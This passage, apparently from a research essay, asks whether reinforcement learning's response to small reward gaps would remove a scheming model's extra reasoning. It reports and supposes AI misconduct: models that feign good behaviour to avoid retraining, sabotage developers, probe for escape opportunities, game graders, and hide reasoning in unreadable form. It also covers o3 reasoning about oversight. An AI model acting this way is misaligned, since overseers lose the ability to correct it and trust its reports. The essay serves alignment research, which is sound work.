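But a reward supplies information about whatever it favors, including its biases, so the bits can help the policy raise its reward without teaching it what the developer wanted. A small gap also supplies far less than one bit per response. For a feature at 50 percent with a gap of 0.05σ, each rollout provides about 0.0005 bits of evidence that the gap exists, and the 14,400 rollouts in the earlier calculation provide about 6.5 bits in total. That may be enough to learn one habit that works on every prompt, but it would cover few topics if the policy had to learn a separate behavior for each.

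## Does the evidence carry over to the cost of hidden reasoning?

A model might behave well in training because it expects this to bring it power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this scheming. For example, a model with a goal its developers would reject might reason that they would retrain it if they found out, and so give them the answers they want until it can escape their control. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a model trained with standard methods that is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than people and able to understand its own training.

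A schemer and an honest model can give the same answers, so a reward based on answers may not distinguish them. But the schemer has to do extra reasoning. If RL acts on very small reward gaps, training might remove that reasoning even if it lowers the reward only slightly.

### The speed argument

Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It must also keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take over, since an apparent chance may be a trap. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must plan and hide the sabotage. Carlsmith thinks that deciding to do well in training probably takes little reasoning, that checking is harder under close monitoring, and that sabotage is harder still. Too much checking would hurt the model's performance on its task, but waiting for an unmistakable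 opportunity would give the developers time to make escape more difficult.

To estimate how much computation hidden reasoning uses, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform just under 10,000 sequential steps per input. If the model must spend ten steps deciding to play along before it can start its task, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation.

Scheming may also have an advantage, because so many goals would lead a model to scheme that training could settle on one that is simple to represent. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal would save at most a millionth of the model's parameters. Carlsmith therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, but calls the calculation hazy. The ten steps might run in parallel with work on the task, and a model with memory might not have to repeat them.

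Extra reasoning could affect training in two ways, which Carlsmith keeps separate. It might lower the reward by leaving less capacity for the task, or the optimizer might favor faster computations even when the reward is the same. A reader commenting on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay about which motives RL favors, argues that RL can select against a way of thinking for being slow only if the slowness lowers reward.

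The comment seems right about reasoning inside the network. In a standard language model, every token passes through every layer, whether or not the layer does anything useful, so leaving out the ten steps saves no time. The steps matter to RL only if they displace or disturb something that would have improved the answer. However, a developer can directly penalize the length of visible reasoning.

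Carlsmith also warns that a saving of 0.1 percent could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. How much such savings matter depends on slack, the room that training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. Carlsmith guesses that RL fine-tuning has more slack than pretraining, and that longer training reduces it.

Carlsmith could not define slack precisely, but resolution measures part of it. A run that reliably responds to reward gaps of 0.005σ has less slack than one that doesn't respond to any gap below 0.05σ. If training can't respond to the disadvantage of the extra reasoning, it probably can't respond to the advantage of using fewer parameters either. The expected outcome then depends mostly on how likely scheming seemed before considering either effect.

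### The argument from amplified biases

The spread of long answers and flattery might suggest that RL has very little slack. The argument would go as follows:

1. RL amplifies behavior that has a small but consistent advantage in reward.
2. A schemer's extra reasoning creates such a gap, because it slightly but consistently lowers reward.
3. Therefore, RL selects against the extra reasoning, and so against scheming.

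One reason the evidence might carry over is that the cost of hidden reasoning would recur. If a model thinks about its long-term goal on every prompt, training on a question about the sky and on a question about taxes would discourage the same internal computation. These updates could add up over the whole run, as they do for answer length.

### Can RL act on a gap this small?

The known cases don't show RL acting on gaps as small as the ones this argument depends on. The WebGPT policy became wordier under a large length gap, about 1.15σ, and most of the errors that researchers deliberately added to rewards were also large.

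Suppose, for illustration, that extra reasoning appears in half of all rollouts and lowers the average reward by 0.001σ. With a right-or-wrong reward and a success rate near 50 percent, this is one additional failure in 2,000 attempts. By the earlier standard-error formula, detecting the gap at three standard errors would take about 36 million rollouts, which is 2,500 times as many as a gap of 0.05σ would require and more than 20 times as many as Cheng and colleagues used.

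A large developer might manage 36 million rollouts, which is only 3,600 per step in a run of 10,000 steps. But losing 0.1 percent of a model's computation may lower reward by much less than 0.001σ. If doubling the computation raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, losing 0.1 percent of it would lower the rate by about 0.007 points. That gap would be about 0.00014σ, and detecting it would take roughly 1.7 billion rollouts.

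If training includes a KL penalty, detecting the gap would not be enough to remove the extra reasoning. With the illustration's gap of 0.0005 and a KL coefficient of 0.04, the optimal policy would still do the extra reasoning in 49.7 percent of rollouts, compared with 50 percent at the start.

Carlsmith's example, which makes selection look much more powerful, doesn't fit a gap as small as 0.001σ. It supposes that goals leading to scheming outnumber the others by 2^100 to 1, a ratio Carlsmith made up. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to overcome those odds. Halving the set takes one bit of information per step, but with a gap of 0.001σ, a step with 8,192 rollouts provides only about 0.0015 bits. The example may still describe what happens when schemers and honest models behave differently.

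### Does the extra reasoning lower reward at all?

A reward model scores the response, so length and flattery can affect the score directly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) points out that rewards generally don't depend on a model's internal computations or its written reasoning. Hidden reasoning therefore affects the reward only if it changes the response.

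Hidden reasoning may not affect the reward on most tasks, because the model either has enough spare capacity to solve them anyway or would never solve them. It would lower the reward mainly on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. If those made up one task in 50, the average reduction across all tasks would be about a fiftieth of the reduction on those tasks.

The rollouts must also differ in how much of the hidden reasoning they contain. All rollouts for a prompt come from nearly the same weights, so a schemer might do the same hidden reasoning in each one. Subtracting the average reward then cancels the reward they all lose to it, and no response is favored for leaving the reasoning out. Training could still weaken the reasoning if doing so happened to make good answers more likely, because the gradient affects internal computations as well as words. That depends on how the network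 implements the reasoning and the task, which the formula for gaps between rollouts does not cover.

When two ways of thinking earn nearly the same reward, their initial frequencies may matter more than the difference in reward. Geodesic's toy policy chooses among an aligned, a misaligned and an ineffective way of thinking. The first two earn equal rewards in training, and whichever starts out more common receives larger updates and increases its lead. Suppose the misaligned one starts at 30 percent and the aligned one at 20 percent, each earns a reward of 1, and the ineffective one earns nothing. The aligned one would have to earn about 0.23 more than the misaligned one to start catching up, and a difference of 0.0005 would have almost no effect.

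This result depends on how the policy learns. In the idealized model of Heckel and colleagues, which adjusts every probability directly, the ratio between the probabilities of two ways of thinking stays the same if their rewards are equal, so even a tiny gap in reward would favor the better one from the start. With exact gradients, Geodesic's policy also settles on the highest-scoring option if training lasts long enough.

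Some of the reasoning that a schemer needs may even raise reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a stage of RL that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. During this stage, the model increasingly reasoned about how its work might be graded or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which it mentioned that it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Reasoning about grading and oversight also became more common on difficult engineering tasks.

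In one test, reasoning about oversight kept rising while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so more reasoning overall does not explain the increase. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about oversight may be broadly useful for getting high reward. If so, RL won't remove it merely because it takes effort.

A model can think about its grader without having any long-term goal, so these results don't show that RL favors scheming. They do lower the estimate of how much extra reasoning a schemer needs compared with a model that simply wants reward, because both have to work out what the grader rewards. The schemer also has to reason from its long-term goal to the decision to seek reward, and search for opportunities.

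*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study when explicit reasoning about reward takes over. In this model, such reasoning can spread if it initially produces better results than task-specific habits and if what the policy learns in one environment carries over to others. Training on more kinds of environment then lets it take over even if it starts out rarer. The model ignores penalties for long reasoning, and one reader objected that it needs a term for cost. If thinking about reward only adds a step to skills the policy must learn anyway, improving those skills would be more efficient.

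Scheming may lose more reward through actions than through reasoning. Carlsmith notes that sabotage during training loses reward by definition when it departs from the behavior that earns the most. Geodesic adds that schemers sometimes defect, so honest motives may predict rewarded behavior better and become more common, even if they start out much rarer. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training might also remove schemers that struggle to tell traps from real opportunities. Falling for a trap could lower a response's reward by a large fraction of σ, comparable to the gaps in the experiments with planted errors. But a schemer that behaves perfectly until it is certain of success would not lose this reward.

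### Could a model save the effort and keep its goal?

Even if RL did penalize the extra reasoning, it might reduce the reasoning without changing the goal. Carlsmith notes that a model could cache its conclusion, storing "do well in training" instead of rederiving it on every prompt. Looking for opportunities is harder to cache because circumstances change. Still, a model might think about escape only when something unusual in the prompt suggests it, and *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that schemers can use the same fast, task-specific habits as other models. There would then be little or no reward gap on ordinary prompts.

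Caching could also end the scheming. Carlsmith suggests that once the stored conclusion produces good behavior by itself, training may fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) develops a similar idea. A schemer needs some computation that amounts to "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal." If seeking reward is always the best strategy during training, the model never has a reason to stop, and the computation that checks for one may atrophy. The model would then want reward, or something closely tied to it, for its own sake.

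This is a better argument against scheming than the 0.1 percent estimate because it doesn't depend on RL responding to a tiny difference in reward, but that also means amplified biases do little to support it. A computation that never affects a response makes no difference to reward, so something else would have to gradually remove it, such as interference from other updates or a general penalty on large weights. The resulting model might not be safe either. Redwood Research expects models that seek reward to be easier to notice than schemers at first, but warns that training against the warning signs could produce a model that is harder to detect.

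### Models that reason in visible text

Carlsmith's estimate was about reasoning inside a network. Many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a schemer room for many more steps. Written reasoning also varies between rollouts, so RL can compare responses that contain a scheming passage with responses that don't. In this respect, written reasoning is more like answer length than hidden reasoning is.

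Yet RL often leaves useless text in place. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) discusses a model trained to judge loan applications and rewarded for following an undisclosed rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5 percent of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. When the experimenter made it answer immediately, it still followed the rule 74 percent of the time, or 81 percent if the prompt no longer asked for reasoning. The essay concludes that the written reasoning had become mostly unnecessary, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The drop may also mean that the reasoning still helped the model follow the rule.

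According to the essay, once a model can find the answer without its written reasoning, responses earn the same reward with or without unnecessary passages, so the reward doesn't favor shorter ones. The training algorithm could also outweigh a small disadvantage to longer responses, since GRPO and PPO can lengthen responses even when length earns no reward.

A length penalty changes this because unnecessary text then directly lowers the reward. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. If σ is 0.5, a 50-token passage about escaping human control lowers the reward by 0.01σ. When half the rollouts contain the passage, detecting this difference takes about 360,000 rollouts, a hundredth of the number in the earlier illustration. One reader of *Vestigial reasoning in RL* expects that aggressive penalties would remove most useless reasoning. Its author agrees that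 a penalty would probably work, but warns that it would also encourage models to pack more reasoning into fewer tokens, in a form that people can't read.

A model may keep reasoning in a certain way after that reasoning disappears from its text. In one of OpenAI's tests, 54.9 percent of samples contained reasoning about grading or oversight at the end of the RL stage, but 2.7 percent did by the time o3 was deployed. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model had begun to act well for better reasons or had stopped writing this reasoning down.

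*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) gives the most direct reply to the speed argument. It argues that the cost of extra reasoning probably doesn't matter for models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, because this training leaves a lot of room for inefficiency and the policy explores too little to find small efficiency gains.

Its author nevertheless lowered the estimated chance of scheming from about 25 to 15 percent for the first AIs that can make alignment research ten times faster. The essay reports that current models' written reasoning shows no scheming in ordinary training environments, and its explanation does not depend on speed. Models learn most of their reasoning from human text, which rarely shows someone solving mathematics problems as part of a secret plan. The same weights produce both short answers and long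 reasoning, so good behavior in one may carry over to the other. Most of RL also teaches methods for particular tasks, which does little to push a model toward a hidden long-term goal.

The essay proposes an experiment to test the speed argument for visible reasoning. Researchers would start with a model that writes a short scheming passage before each solution, then give it about as much RL as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, with a mild length penalty. The author estimates a 75 percent chance that the scheming would survive. If the passage disappeared, the researchers would still need to check whether the goal had disappeared too, for example by giving the model what looked like a safe opportunity to act on it.
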